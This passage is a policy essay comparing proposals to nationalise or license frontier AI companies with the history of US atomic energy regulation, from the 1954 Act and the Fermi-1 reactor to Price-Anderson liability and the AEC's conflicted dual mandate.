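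By the summer, the discussion had turned to government ownership of shares in AI companies. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government...*, cited a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested each leading developer give the government 5 per cent of its shares. Trump told TIME that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His example was the chipmaker Intel, where the government bought about 9.9 per cent of the shares for $8.9 billion and got no board seat. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, calls for a much larger public stake because he does not want a handful of billionaires to determine how AI affects everyone else.

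A 5 per cent stake would give the public some of the profits but almost no say in what a company trains or releases. It would also give the Treasury a reason to want a higher share price. A half stake could give the public control, but only if the shares carried votes and someone used them to put safety ahead of profit. The AEC controlled its contractors through the plants and material it owned, without holding shares in them.

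### The state's share then and now

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in 2026 prices. The first test took place in July 1945, a little less than three years after General Groves was appointed to run the project in September 1942, according to Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone, according to a Financial Times count compiled after first-quarter earnings and reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their planned spending.

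Four companies therefore expected to spend about twenty times as much in one year as the government spent on the whole project. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the American economy was much smaller in the 1940s. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of national output in its most expensive year, while $725 billion is a little over 2 per cent, between five and six times that share. Some of the $725 billion will also pay for things other than AI, or for buildings abroad. Even after a large deduction for these, private investment is well above the wartime effort, and the Genesis Mission's $5 billion is less than 1 per cent of the companies' planned spending.

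| | Atomic energy in 1946 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Federal budget | Investors, customers and the profits of technology firms |
| Plants | Government property | Data centres that companies own or rent |
| Staff | Employees of contractors and universities, many on government sites | Employees of competing private developers |
| Knowledge | Largely secret under federal law | Partly public, partly trade secrets |

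Staffing is the closest parallel between nuclear energy and AI, since private employers also had most of the nuclear experts. But today's AI developers can pay for new data centres and don't need permission to build them. *Soft Nationalization* reports that frontier AI has more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, and concludes that the government is unlikely to bring them all into one project. It predicts that officials will increase their control in other ways.

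### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, which normally means the market price. There was little to buy when Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites press reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion and that OpenAI is seeking investment at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Together, these valuations equal about half of annual federal spending, and they exclude Google, Meta and xAI. A new owner might also take on the companies' spending commitments. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80 per cent of which it cannot cancel.

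Jennings replies that the companies built on seven decades of taxpayer-funded research. This is a reasonable argument for taxing them, but the federal government has paid for research behind many industries without gaining a right to the companies. Senator Sanders would collect the shares through a tax instead of buying them, which would avoid the purchase price but would surely be challenged in court. The Trump administration has also considered taking a stake, which Fortune (2026) calls "a bailout in a blazer" because the companies are losing tens of billions of dollars a year.

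In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) propose that the government nationalize the companies if investors turn away. This would be cheaper than other plans because the companies would presumably be worth much less by then. It may be the most practical version of public ownership, but it depends on a collapse, and so far investors are reportedly willing to pay more than ever.

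Regulation, such as strict licensing or limits on compute, can also lead to compensation claims. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* notes that courts weigh a rule's economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the character of the government's action. Owners seldom win such cases, so regulation is likely to be far cheaper than purchase.

### Power and talent

Jennings would rather have AI under a government that answers to citizens than under executives who answer to shareholders. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Gibbons also worries about private power and compares the heads of AI companies to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. But nationalisation could put the president in charge of AI as well as nuclear weapons. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer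 of the methods behind modern AI, fears what nationalisation would mean under leaders such as Trump or Putin, according to a passage Tanglao quotes.

Jennings proposes a commission of experts that is "as apolitical as possible". The law protected the AEC's commissioners from dismissal over policy, but the AEC still punished Oppenheimer after he gave unwelcome advice. An AI commission would also control a technology that people use to write, search and argue, so a government that misused it could do much more widespread damage.

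R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* warns that companies could come to control the commission. It quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who thought that an agency responsible for an industry's performance would gradually confuse the public interest with the interests of the companies it relied on. Kahn later ran the board that regulated airline routes and fares, and decided that the only solution was to abolish it. His argument applies especially to a public owner that depends on a few contractors, because punishing them would hurt its own programme.

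Nationalization is also difficult because the government cannot take a company's employees. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* observes that researchers could leave. Contracting is a partial solution. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, points to DOE's long experience of working with technology companies through the contractors that run its laboratories. A contractor can pay more than the civil service and let its employees keep the same employer. It cannot make them stay if they dislike the new owner, and in 2026 nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter opposing some military uses of their models. Researchers who left could do the same work for a company abroad, which nuclear scientists could not do in 1947.

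### The race and the Manhattan Project framing

The physicist Max Tegmark responded to the US-China Commission's recommendation by calling a race to AGI "a suicide race", according to Common Dreams. According to the same article, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke its rivals to sabotage its efforts, perhaps by attacking its data centres. A national project would be a more obvious target than several competing companies.

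Supporters reply that China will race regardless of what the United States does. The National Interest (2025) argues that China is applying the lessons of the Manhattan Project while Washington misreads them. Jennings fears an AI infrastructure under Xi Jinping more than runaway AI. These concerns are a real reason not to fall far behind, but they do not show that a government project would be faster than companies already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

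The risk that model weights will be stolen gives the government a stronger reason to become involved. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that if AI becomes an input to thousands of products, the state can protect AI's military uses without running the whole industry. A commenter replied that an adversary who stole an AGI's weights would have the hard part done, so the government would have to help guard the weights and the researchers who knew how to produce them. He may well be right, but the government could require good security, and help provide it, without owning the companies.

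Gibbons takes her warning from the start of the Manhattan Project. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter by Leo Szilard warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be building a uranium bomb. Einstein later called signing it his biggest regret. Germany had decided by the summer of 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, just before the American effort began in earnest. The fear was reasonable in 1939, and for years nobody in Washington could be sure whether Germany was building a bomb. But the project continued after Germany's defeat, which suggests that a government may find it hard to stop racing even after its rival has dropped out.

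Gibbons thinks the United States needs time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, and that a project whose purpose is speed would allow less of it. She also argues that keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control looks much easier than doing the same for advanced AI. She says companies should build stricter test environments that AI agents cannot escape, and that the public may need a delay in releasing more capable models and strict limits on AI that improves itself. A government could require all of this of private companies, and would still have to do the same work if it built the models itself.

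## Licensing and liability for private reactors after 1954

In 1954 Congress ended the government's monopoly on reactors. Companies could now own them if the AEC licensed each one and the fuel stayed government property. The country did not urgently need the electricity. A presidential commission had suggested in 1952 that the world might face serious shortages of fossil fuels by 1975, which left about two decades to prepare. Mazuzan and Walker find that politicians worried more about prestige. Britain was making progress with power reactors, and Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, warned in 1953 that countries short of power would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won what he called the nuclear power race. President Eisenhower also wanted a peaceful use of the atom to counterbalance the arms race, and he believed private firms would develop it more cheaply than the government could.

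### What the 1954 Act required

George Norris, a lawyer for the Joint Committee, took the Act's licensing provisions almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934, which regulated radio stations. A broadcaster needed one permission to build a station and another to transmit. A power company likewise needed a construction permit before building a reactor and an operating licence before loading the fuel and running it.

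The applicant had to give the AEC enough information to show that the reactor would provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define adequate protection and hardly discussed the dangers. Its members did not want the law to be too specific, so they left the standards to the AEC's experts. The AEC's regulations required "reasonable assurance" of safety but gave officials only general guidance on how to judge it. The Act also provided separate licences for commercial reactors and for research and demonstration. Since no reactor could yet compete with coal, the early power plants received research and demonstration licences. Congress told the AEC to regulate reactors with these licences as lightly as public safety allowed.

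The AEC thought it impractical for the government to keep owning the fuel in private reactors. The Joint Committee insisted on government ownership because it believed Congress would never let companies own enough fissile material for weapons. Companies leased their fuel from the government until Congress changed the law in 1964.

The AEC was less strict about how companies looked after nuclear material. Harold Price, the lawyer who ran its licensing work, first drafted rules that required double-entry accounts, regular measurements and detailed precautions against theft. The commissioners found these too burdensome. Price then argued that companies would guard the material out of self-interest, because it was "more valuable than gold". Lewis Strauss, the chairman, objected that an enemy might secretly collect enough for a bomb, but he gave way after Price assured him that inspections would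 help prevent this.

AI companies could use the same argument about their model weights, which they already have commercial reasons to protect. The argument has the same weakness here. If a hostile state obtains a company's weights, the company loses some business, but other people may suffer most of the damage, so self-interest alone will probably not make the company spend enough on security.

### From application to decision

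An applicant began by writing a hazards summary report, which described the reactor, its site, the nearby population and the ways radioactive material might escape. The AEC's hazards staff reviewed it. In 1955 the staff consisted of one reactor engineer, one physicist and two secretaries, but it grew to fourteen professionals within a year.

The report then went to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of part-time outside experts. The physicist Edward Teller had chaired its predecessor, which some of his friends called the Committee for Reactor Prevention. Teller asked designers to imagine the worst possible accident and show that their design ruled it out. His committee then tried to think of a plausible accident that was worse, and rejected the analysis if it found one. Teller reasoned that reactor engineers could not learn by trial and error, as makers of cars and aircraft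 had, because a single error might endanger a city.

The staff weighed the committee's advice with its own analysis and made a recommendation to the five commissioners, who voted on the permit. The commissioners could hold a public hearing first, but for the earliest power reactors they granted the permit without one and gave objectors thirty days to request a hearing. Once the company had built the reactor, it applied for an operating licence, and the AEC reviewed the reactor's safety again.

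### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a consortium led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. Fermi-1 was a fast breeder, designed to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium at least as quickly as it used up its own fuel. Its coolant would be liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. Nobody had run a fast breeder close to this size. The AEC had a small experimental one in Idaho, but part of its core had melted two months before the application, in an incident that lasted two seconds. Scientists there were testing the reactor's stability when an operator used a slow shutdown mechanism instead of the fast one.

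The advisory committee met on 3 June 1956 and wrote to the AEC three days later. It had found no evidence that the design was unsafe, but too little information to show that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The members wanted to know why the Idaho reactor had become unstable and whether Fermi-1's containment building would withstand a melted core. They doubted that research would answer these questions before the company's planned start of operation in 1959 or 1960. Harvey Brooks, who led the committee's work on the reactor, told AEC officials that he was about 95 per cent confident that experiments would answer them. Some of his colleagues were as little as 50 per cent confident.

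Brooks raised a different worry in a separate letter. He expected surprises that nobody had thought to test for, many of them matters of "apparently trivial detail", and thought a prototype was the best way to expose them.

Price's staff responded to the committee's doubts by saying that the company now planned many of the tests the committee had recommended, and that the AEC would expand its own research. On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one to issue a permit, with Murray against. Commissioner Harold Vance said the AEC would not ordinarily issue one until it was satisfied about safety, but that waiting might delay an important programme. Under the conditional permit, the company had to resolve the open questions before it could run the reactor. Strauss had already told Congress that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August, which strengthened critics' suspicion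 that the AEC had issued the permit because it wanted to promote reactors.

Three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked for a hearing. It was the first public proceeding to examine the safety of a nuclear plant, and it lasted, with long breaks, from January to August 1957. The physicist Hans Bethe, a consultant to the company, testified that low-power tests would reveal any instability before it became dangerous. Manson Benedict of the advisory committee agreed that such tests could work, but wanted scientists to find the cause of the Idaho accident first.

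The unions had trouble finding experts of their own. Price had told AEC employees not to testify voluntarily for anyone but the agency, and had warned AEC consultants that doing so might break conflict-of-interest laws. Critics of an AI licence could have similar trouble, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

The AEC upheld the permit in 1959, when construction was well under way. The unions sued, arguing that the Act required the same finding of safety before construction as before operation, and that once a company had spent heavily on a reactor, the pressure to let it run would be irresistible. A federal appeals court ruled for them two to one in June 1960, but a year later the Supreme Court reversed that decision seven to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers*. The majority held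 that the AEC could allow construction on a provisional judgement of safety, because it would have to make a definite finding before allowing operation. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, thought this approach far too lighthearted for such a dangerous technology.

Fermi-1 started up in 1963. On 5 October 1966 a piece of zirconium came loose beneath the core and blocked the flow of sodium, and fuel in two assemblies partly melted. The operators shut the reactor down and nobody was hurt. Repairs took almost four years, and the plant closed for good in 1972. The loose piece belonged to a structure meant to spread out melted fuel so that it could not collect and restart the chain reaction, a danger the advisers had raised in 1956. The accident was of the kind Brooks had feared, and it came from a detail nobody had thought important.

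### Two-step licensing for AI

This record gives some support to licensing an immature technology. The AEC had no settled standards and its advisers disagreed, yet they identified the main known dangers and persuaded the company to plan more tests. An AI regulator could use Teller's method, which needs no history of accidents. The regulator would ask a developer to describe the worst thing a planned model might do, then have outside experts try to think of something worse. Fermi-1 also shows the method's limits. Reactors had containment buildings for accidents that reviewers failed to imagine, but an open-weight model has no comparable safeguard once people have downloaded it.

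The two steps would suit AI less well. A reactor without fuel cannot melt down, so the AEC could leave hard questions open during construction and risk only the company's money. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a permit to train a model and a later licence to release it. But a model acquires its dangerous abilities during training. Its developer's staff may use it for months before release, and a thief could copy the weights as soon as they exist. A regulator that left its main decision until release would be too late to prevent some harm, so the training permit would need rules on security and internal use.

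The unions' argument about sunk costs also applies to AI. Delay would be more expensive for AI developers because a model may be out of date within a year, whereas the AEC expected to supply a reactor with fuel for a forty-year licence. But a developer can often retrain or restrict a model that fails a test, which is much easier than rebuilding a reactor.

### Insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

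The government bore the cost of any accident while it owned every reactor, but private owners needed insurance. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic business, told Congress in 1954 that a major accident could cost more than a company and its insurer had. Insurers had almost no accidents from which to calculate a price, so the AEC gave ten of their executives security clearances to study its data. By 1956 the insurers had organised pools that could offer about $60 million for each reactor. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million. The pools' coverage was still too little for the utilities, and Consolidated Edison, which planned a reactor near New York City, said it would not load the fuel until someone solved the problem.

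People living near a reactor had as much reason to worry. The consortium behind Fermi-1 expected to spend about $43 million on the project, and its members could leave at any time. After a large accident, victims who won in court might have collected little beyond the insurance.

The Joint Committee proposed that the government provide another $500 million of cover. Mazuzan and Walker report that James Ramey, the committee's staff director, suggested the figure because it was halfway between zero and a billion. The AEC wanted no limit because nobody knew how large the losses could be. In June 1956 it estimated that the worst accident at a reactor the size of one planned in Illinois could cause up to $900 million in property damage. The committee kept its limit, but the bill failed that year because of a partisan dispute over whether the government should build more reactors itself.

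A fuller accident study from Brookhaven National Laboratory, usually called by its report number, WASH-740, appeared in March 1957. It assumed a reactor that produced 500 megawatts of heat, stood about thirty miles from a city of a million people, and had built up a large stock of radioactive material over 180 days of operation. In the worst case, half of this material escaped in weather that carried it towards people. The study estimated that this would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. If the containment held, there would be no deaths among the public. The Brookhaven scientists thought the worst case extremely unlikely but could not calculate its probability. Experts guessed that the yearly chance of a major release from one reactor was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

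Later that year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The owner of a large reactor had to buy all the private insurance available, then $60 million, and the government added $500 million. The cover extended to anyone legally responsible for an accident, including the reactor's designers and suppliers. Victims could collect no more than the total of $560 million unless Congress voted them more. That was 8 per cent of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case. Partly because of the Fermi dispute, the act also required the advisory committee to publish its reports on power reactors and the AEC to hold a hearing on every application to build one.

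Congress amended the scheme in 1966 to have reactor owners waive most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. In 1975 it began to replace the government's money with a pool financed by the owners. Today each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every owner in the country must pay up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments. With some 95 reactors, this makes about $16 billion available. The law now runs until 2065. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and no accident has yet required money from the pool.

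### Federal rules and the growth of the industry

Emily de La Bruyère, who studies Chinese economic strategy at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, recommends the 1954 Act as a model for regulating AI. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), she argues that the Act's single federal regulator helped the United States lead in nuclear technology and kept civilian and military uses safe and secure. She concludes that a country with a great-power rival and a disruptive technology needs clear, centralised rules that encourage business.

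Industry wanted clear rules. McCune expected atomic energy to become one of the most heavily regulated American industries, but he told Congress this need not hold it back if companies knew what they were allowed to do. The Act alone attracted few companies, and within four months the AEC was offering to waive fuel charges for seven years, do some research for free and pay for more research. In Made by History's *What Happens When Big Tech Goes Nuclear?*, the historian Jayita Sarkar writes that the industry accepted regulation because the government was paying for most of its plants. This seems too strong, because the owners of two of the largest early reactors, in Illinois and near New York City, chose to build without help from the AEC's subsidy programme. Even so, Consolidated Edison would not run its reactor near New York without protection from liability.

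The claim about security also needs qualifying. Made by History describes how the American company Vitro International sold India blueprints for a plutonium separation plant, which helped India's weapons programme. Sarkar concludes that only the federal government could write rules for such sales, so she and de La Bruyère largely agree on this point.

The 1954 Act helped business mainly by lifting a ban, and AI companies face no such ban. A single set of federal rules might spare them a patchwork of state laws, but they are investing hundreds of billions of dollars without one. The early nuclear industry is stronger evidence that companies will enter a dangerous field sooner if the government takes over part of the risk.

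### Nuclear-style liability for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes a version of the nuclear scheme for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Only the developer of the frontier model involved would be liable, whether or not it had been careless. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance.

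Without such a rule, a developer has too little reason to worry about damage beyond what it could pay for, because bankruptcy limits its losses. Insurance turns some of that distant risk into an annual premium. Trout also expects insurers to act somewhat like regulators, as they have in nuclear power, by studying the risks, monitoring their customers and advising them on preventing losses. Trout does not regard this as a substitute for regulation.

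The upper limit on liability is the hardest part of Price-Anderson to defend. Chet Holifield, a California congressman on the Joint Committee, objected to the bill in 1956 because "hardheaded insurance companies" would not cover the full risk and he saw no reason why the public should. Economists call the limit a subsidy but disagree about its size. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million.

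Removing the liability limit would not necessarily spare taxpayers. Japanese law does not cap reactor operators' liability, but after the 2011 Fukushima accident the operator owed far more than it could pay, and the state had to keep it in business so it could compensate victims. The payments have passed ten trillion yen, several times what the American pool could provide.

In 1957 Congress could argue that the limit would help start an industry. AI companies need no such help, and some have valuations of a trillion dollars or more. A limit would excuse them from paying claims they might be able to afford. The more useful parts of Trout's proposal, compulsory insurance and liability without proof of carelessness, could work without a limit on the developer's liability. An insurer needs a limit on its own policy, but the developer could remain liable for damages above that amount.

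Insurers would also have to price the risk with very little data, as they did for reactors. With reactors, though, Brookhaven's scientists could work out the consequences of an accident from the amount of radioactive material, the weather and the number of people nearby, even though they could not calculate how likely one was. Nobody can measure an AI model's capacity for harm this way, because the harm depends on what people ask the model to do and what other systems it can reach. A new model may also behave differently from the one whose record the insurer has studied. Insurers would probably begin with small policies and many exclusions, and would need access to confidential test results, as reactor insurers needed the AEC's.

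In a second paper from 2024, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout suggests that the government cover the largest losses and charge developers a fee that rises with the risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk in surveys designed to reward honest answers. The AEC also had trouble setting a fee in 1956. Its staff argued that nobody could calculate a sound one, the Bureau of the Budget replied that free cover would be a subsidy, and the AEC gave way and added an annual charge to its bill. A survey's estimate of AI risk might be unreliable too, since the experts behind WASH-740 gave estimates that differed by a factor of ten thousand.

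An AI liability pool like the one for reactors would have far fewer members. If five AI developers had to provide $16 billion between them, each would owe $3.2 billion. They could probably raise that much, but the pool would be weakest when several developers had losses from the same flaw in their models.

It may also be impossible to tell whose model caused the harm. A reactor stands in one place, and investigators can measure what leaks from it. Even so, it is hard to trace an individual illness to a leak, and the courts rejected the claims of about 2,000 people who blamed Three Mile Island for their health problems. An AI model may pass from its developer to a company that modifies it, then to another that builds it into a product, and then to a customer who misuses it. A criminal might use three models from different developers and learn the most important step from a textbook. Trout's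 rule would settle which company in the chain had to pay, but a court would still have to decide which model was involved and whether the harm would have happened without it.

This would be easiest when a model did the damage itself while running on its developer's own computers, because the developer would have records of what it did. It would be hardest with open-weight models, which people can run in private without keeping any records. Making developers liable for every serious misuse of these models might in practice stop them from publishing any. Congress should decide openly whether to accept that result, instead of leaving it to the price of insurance.

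## How promotion and regulation in one agency led to the break-up of 1974

The Fermi permit convinced some critics as early as 1956 that the AEC could not fairly judge a reactor it wanted to see built. Most AEC officials saw little conflict in the 1954 Act's dual mandate to promote and regulate nuclear power, because a bad accident would also ruin the industry. They worried more about excessive caution. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), by the NRC's former historian, finds that this opinion was common among Libby's colleagues.

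### Staff, money and attention

Regulation was a small part of the AEC's work. The regulatory staff grew from 339 people in 1964 to 540 in 1971, in an agency of about 7,000. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman from 1961 to 1971, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on regulation. Walker writes that other divisions considered it a backwater. They knew reactor safety was vital, but they also feared that zealous regulators would interfere with their programmes. It suited them to keep the regulatory staff isolated, small and overworked.

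The regulators depended on one of these divisions, Milton Shaw's Division of Reactor Development and Technology, to fund their safety research. Shaw was also responsible for the fast breeder reactor, the AEC's most important civilian project. When the White House budget office refused him the increase he wanted, he moved money to the breeder. Spending on safety research for light-water reactors, the ordinary water-cooled type that utilities were buying by the dozen, fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. Shaw was following his superiors' priorities, since the commissioners and the Joint Committee both wanted the breeder quickly.

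The AEC also bent its own legal categories to help the industry. In the mid-1960s it announced that nuclear power could compete with coal, yet it kept licensing power stations as research facilities on the grounds that their "practical value" was unproven. This spared utilities an antitrust review until Congress changed the law in 1970. The AEC's own reactors needed no licence, and its director of regulation could advise on their safety but had no authority over them.

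### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Joint Committee had nine members from each house, and at most five of each nine could come from one party. It was the only joint committee that could consider bills and recommend them to Congress. Both houses sent it every bill on atomic energy and usually passed what it approved. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of all its activities, so members could object to plans while there was still time to change them. By the early 1960s the committee also authorised the AEC's entire budget.

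An agency in trouble with one committee can usually look for friends on another. The AEC could not, and neither could its critics.

The committee's members stayed long enough to learn the subject. Chet Holifield, who had run a menswear shop and never finished high school, served from 1946 to 1974. Some of the committee's interventions improved safety. After the Fermi dispute it made public hearings compulsory, and in 1962 it persuaded the AEC to put technical experts on the boards that held them. It also worried that manufacturers were making reactors larger too quickly.

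Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted more reactors, and they complained much more about slow licensing than lax licensing. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, became an AEC commissioner in 1962 after Representative Chet Holifield lobbied the White House for him. In 1971 Holifield told AEC officials that they were becoming too permissive towards members of the public who intervened in licensing cases. Craig Hosmer, the committee's senior Republican, once got a standing ovation from an industry audience for suggesting, half in jest, that Congress should abolish the advisory committee of outside safety experts.

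### Partial separation and the reactor boom

The AEC knew that its dual mandate looked bad and tried to fix this without breaking itself up. In 1961 it separated Harold Price and his regulatory staff from the general manager, who ran the promotional programmes, and had Price report directly to the commissioners. In 1963 the regulatory staff moved to Bethesda, Maryland, eighteen miles from headquarters, although the immediate reason was a shortage of office space. In 1969 the AEC set up a panel to hear appeals in licensing cases, so that the commissioners would decide fewer of them.

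The same five commissioners still made policy for both promotion and regulation. Price complained in 1971 that the public saw every part of the licensing process as nuclear promotion. Officials accepted that a separate regulator would come one day, but Price and Seaborg had remarked in 1970 that the AEC had been predicting one "in five or ten years" since 1955.

The industry grew faster than expected. Utilities ordered seven reactors in 1965, twenty in 1966 and thirty-one in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent and the regulatory staff by about 50 per cent. In 1965 the AEC asked a panel to suggest improvements to licensing, but six of its seven members worked for nuclear companies or advised them. The panel praised the staff and recommended halving the time needed for a construction permit, to about six months. By 1970 a permit took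 more than eighteen months on average.

The new plants were also much bigger. A utility ordered the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey in 1963. Before the plant began commercial operation in 1969, the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger ones. Engineers had expected a small reactor's containment building to hold the radioactive material even if the fuel melted. In a large reactor, however, the molten fuel might burn through the floor, so safety depended on keeping the fuel from melting.

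### Low doses of radiation

The first serious public attack on the AEC's standards came from two scientists it paid, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who studied the health effects of radiation at the Livermore laboratory in California. In 1969 Tamplin examined a claim that fallout from bomb tests had caused 400,000 infant and foetal deaths. He put the number at about 4,000. AEC officials liked the rebuttal but urged him to keep his own estimate for a separate technical paper, and he refused.

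That autumn the two men turned to the limit on the public's average exposure, 170 millirem a year. (A millirem is a unit of radiation dose, and natural sources gave the average American roughly 100 a year.) Assuming that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose, they calculated that exposing the whole population to the limit would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. They wanted the limit cut to a tenth. The AEC replied that nuclear plants exposed people to far less than the limit, which was true but did not explain why the limit had to be so high.

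Walker credits Seaborg with resisting pressure to punish the two scientists, but Livermore took away most of Tamplin's staff. Tamplin and Gofman called this a reprisal, which the laboratory denied. In 1971 the AEC proposed that new plants limit their neighbours' exposure to about 5 millirem a year, and in 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the old limit was needlessly high. The committee's best estimate was about 6,000 cancer deaths a year if everyone received 170 millirem. Gofman and Tamplin had probably exaggerated the danger, but they were right that the AEC could tighten its rules without stopping the industry.

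### Calvert Cliffs

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their major decisions. Power stations release large amounts of warm water, but the AEC had long maintained that its authority covered radiation and not heat. The AEC wrote narrow rules to carry out the act. Its hearing boards would consider environmental matters other than radiation only if someone raised them, and not at all in cases that had begun before March 1971. The AEC would not make its own assessment of a plant's effects on water quality if another agency had certified that the plant met that agency's standards.

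Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, which was under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued the AEC. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. AEC* that the agency's rules for applying the National Environmental Policy Act made "a mockery of the Act". The ruling required the AEC to weigh the full environmental harm of each plant against its benefits, whether or not anyone objected. Licensing nearly stopped while the staff prepared the new analyses.

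James Schlesinger, an economist who became chairman the following month, decided not to appeal. In October he told an industry meeting that the AEC's job was to serve the public, and that companies should fight their own political battles. A determined chairman could therefore change the agency's attitude without a new law. But Schlesinger left in early 1973, and by then a dispute over emergency cooling had damaged the agency more than the court ruling had.

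### The core-cooling hearings

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. By 1970 the AEC had approved dozens of large plants that relied on such systems, but nobody had tested one in a working reactor. The AEC was building a reactor in Idaho to do this. In 1967 the contractor had planned to begin the nuclear experiments in 1971, but design changes, poor management, strict quality rules and tight budgets had since delayed them until at least late 1974.

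In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small preliminary tests. They heated a model core with electricity, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. High-pressure steam blocked the coolant, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The model was a poor imitation of a power station, with a core nine inches long instead of twelve feet. It also had one cooling loop instead of two to four, which gave the water fewer paths into the core. But the computer models that the AEC used to judge real plants had not predicted this result. One of the scientists thought emergency systems would probably work but admitted that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

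Engineers at Oak Ridge had meanwhile tested the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Manufacturers claimed the tubes would survive below 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit. Oak Ridge found they became brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or thirty-five minutes at 1,950. Brittle tubes can shatter, and if the core collapses, water can't circulate through it. The tubes also swelled more than industry tests had suggested, which could block the water.

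Price appointed a group of senior staff, led by the engineer Stephen Hanauer, to study the problem, and tried to avoid public discussion until the group reported. Five plants were ready for a licensing decision, and the Joint Committee was preparing hearings on why licensing took so long. Hanauer soon learned from one of Shaw's managers that the Idaho team had dismantled its test equipment to build a better version and had no money to reassemble the old equipment. Eight of the twelve researchers supporting the main project were about to lose their jobs, and Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

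In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules that required companies to show by calculation that the tubes would stay below 2,300 degrees. Two of its own engineers, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had told their superiors that nobody could predict the systems' performance well enough to base licences on the predictions. Objectors raised the same doubts in one licensing case after another, so the AEC held a single national hearing on the rules. The hearing opened in January 1972 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript over eighteen months. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned the witnesses on behalf of about sixty organisations.

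Their questions exposed the disagreement inside the AEC. Rosen and Colmar repeated their doubts under oath. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge named more than two dozen colleagues in the AEC and its laboratories who shared his reservations. A manager at the company that now ran the Idaho tests said that Shaw's division was holding back reports, partly to avoid answering questions from the public. Alvin Weinberg, a pioneer of the light-water reactor who directed Oak Ridge until he lost the post in 1973, recalled in his memoirs that Holifield had told him it might be time to leave nuclear energy if he was worried about reactor safety.

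Another exchange remained private until 1978. In September 1972 Hanauer suggested that the AEC stop approving a type of compact containment building that he considered risky. Joseph Hendrie, a senior licensing official, replied that the idea was attractive but that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". A regulator without a duty to promote nuclear power might have reached the same decision, but it would have had less reason to consider the industry's survival.

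In May 1973 the new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw, who resigned. The final rules, issued that December, lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees and tightened the methods of calculation. The Idaho laboratory did not run its first full experiment with nuclear fuel until December 1978, when the emergency system kept the fuel cooler than the computer models had predicted. The designs were better than the critics had feared, but neither side could have known this in 1971. The AEC had licensed reactors much faster than it had tested them, and had hidden its engineers' uncertainty from the people who would live near them.

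### Safety, energy and the Act of 1974

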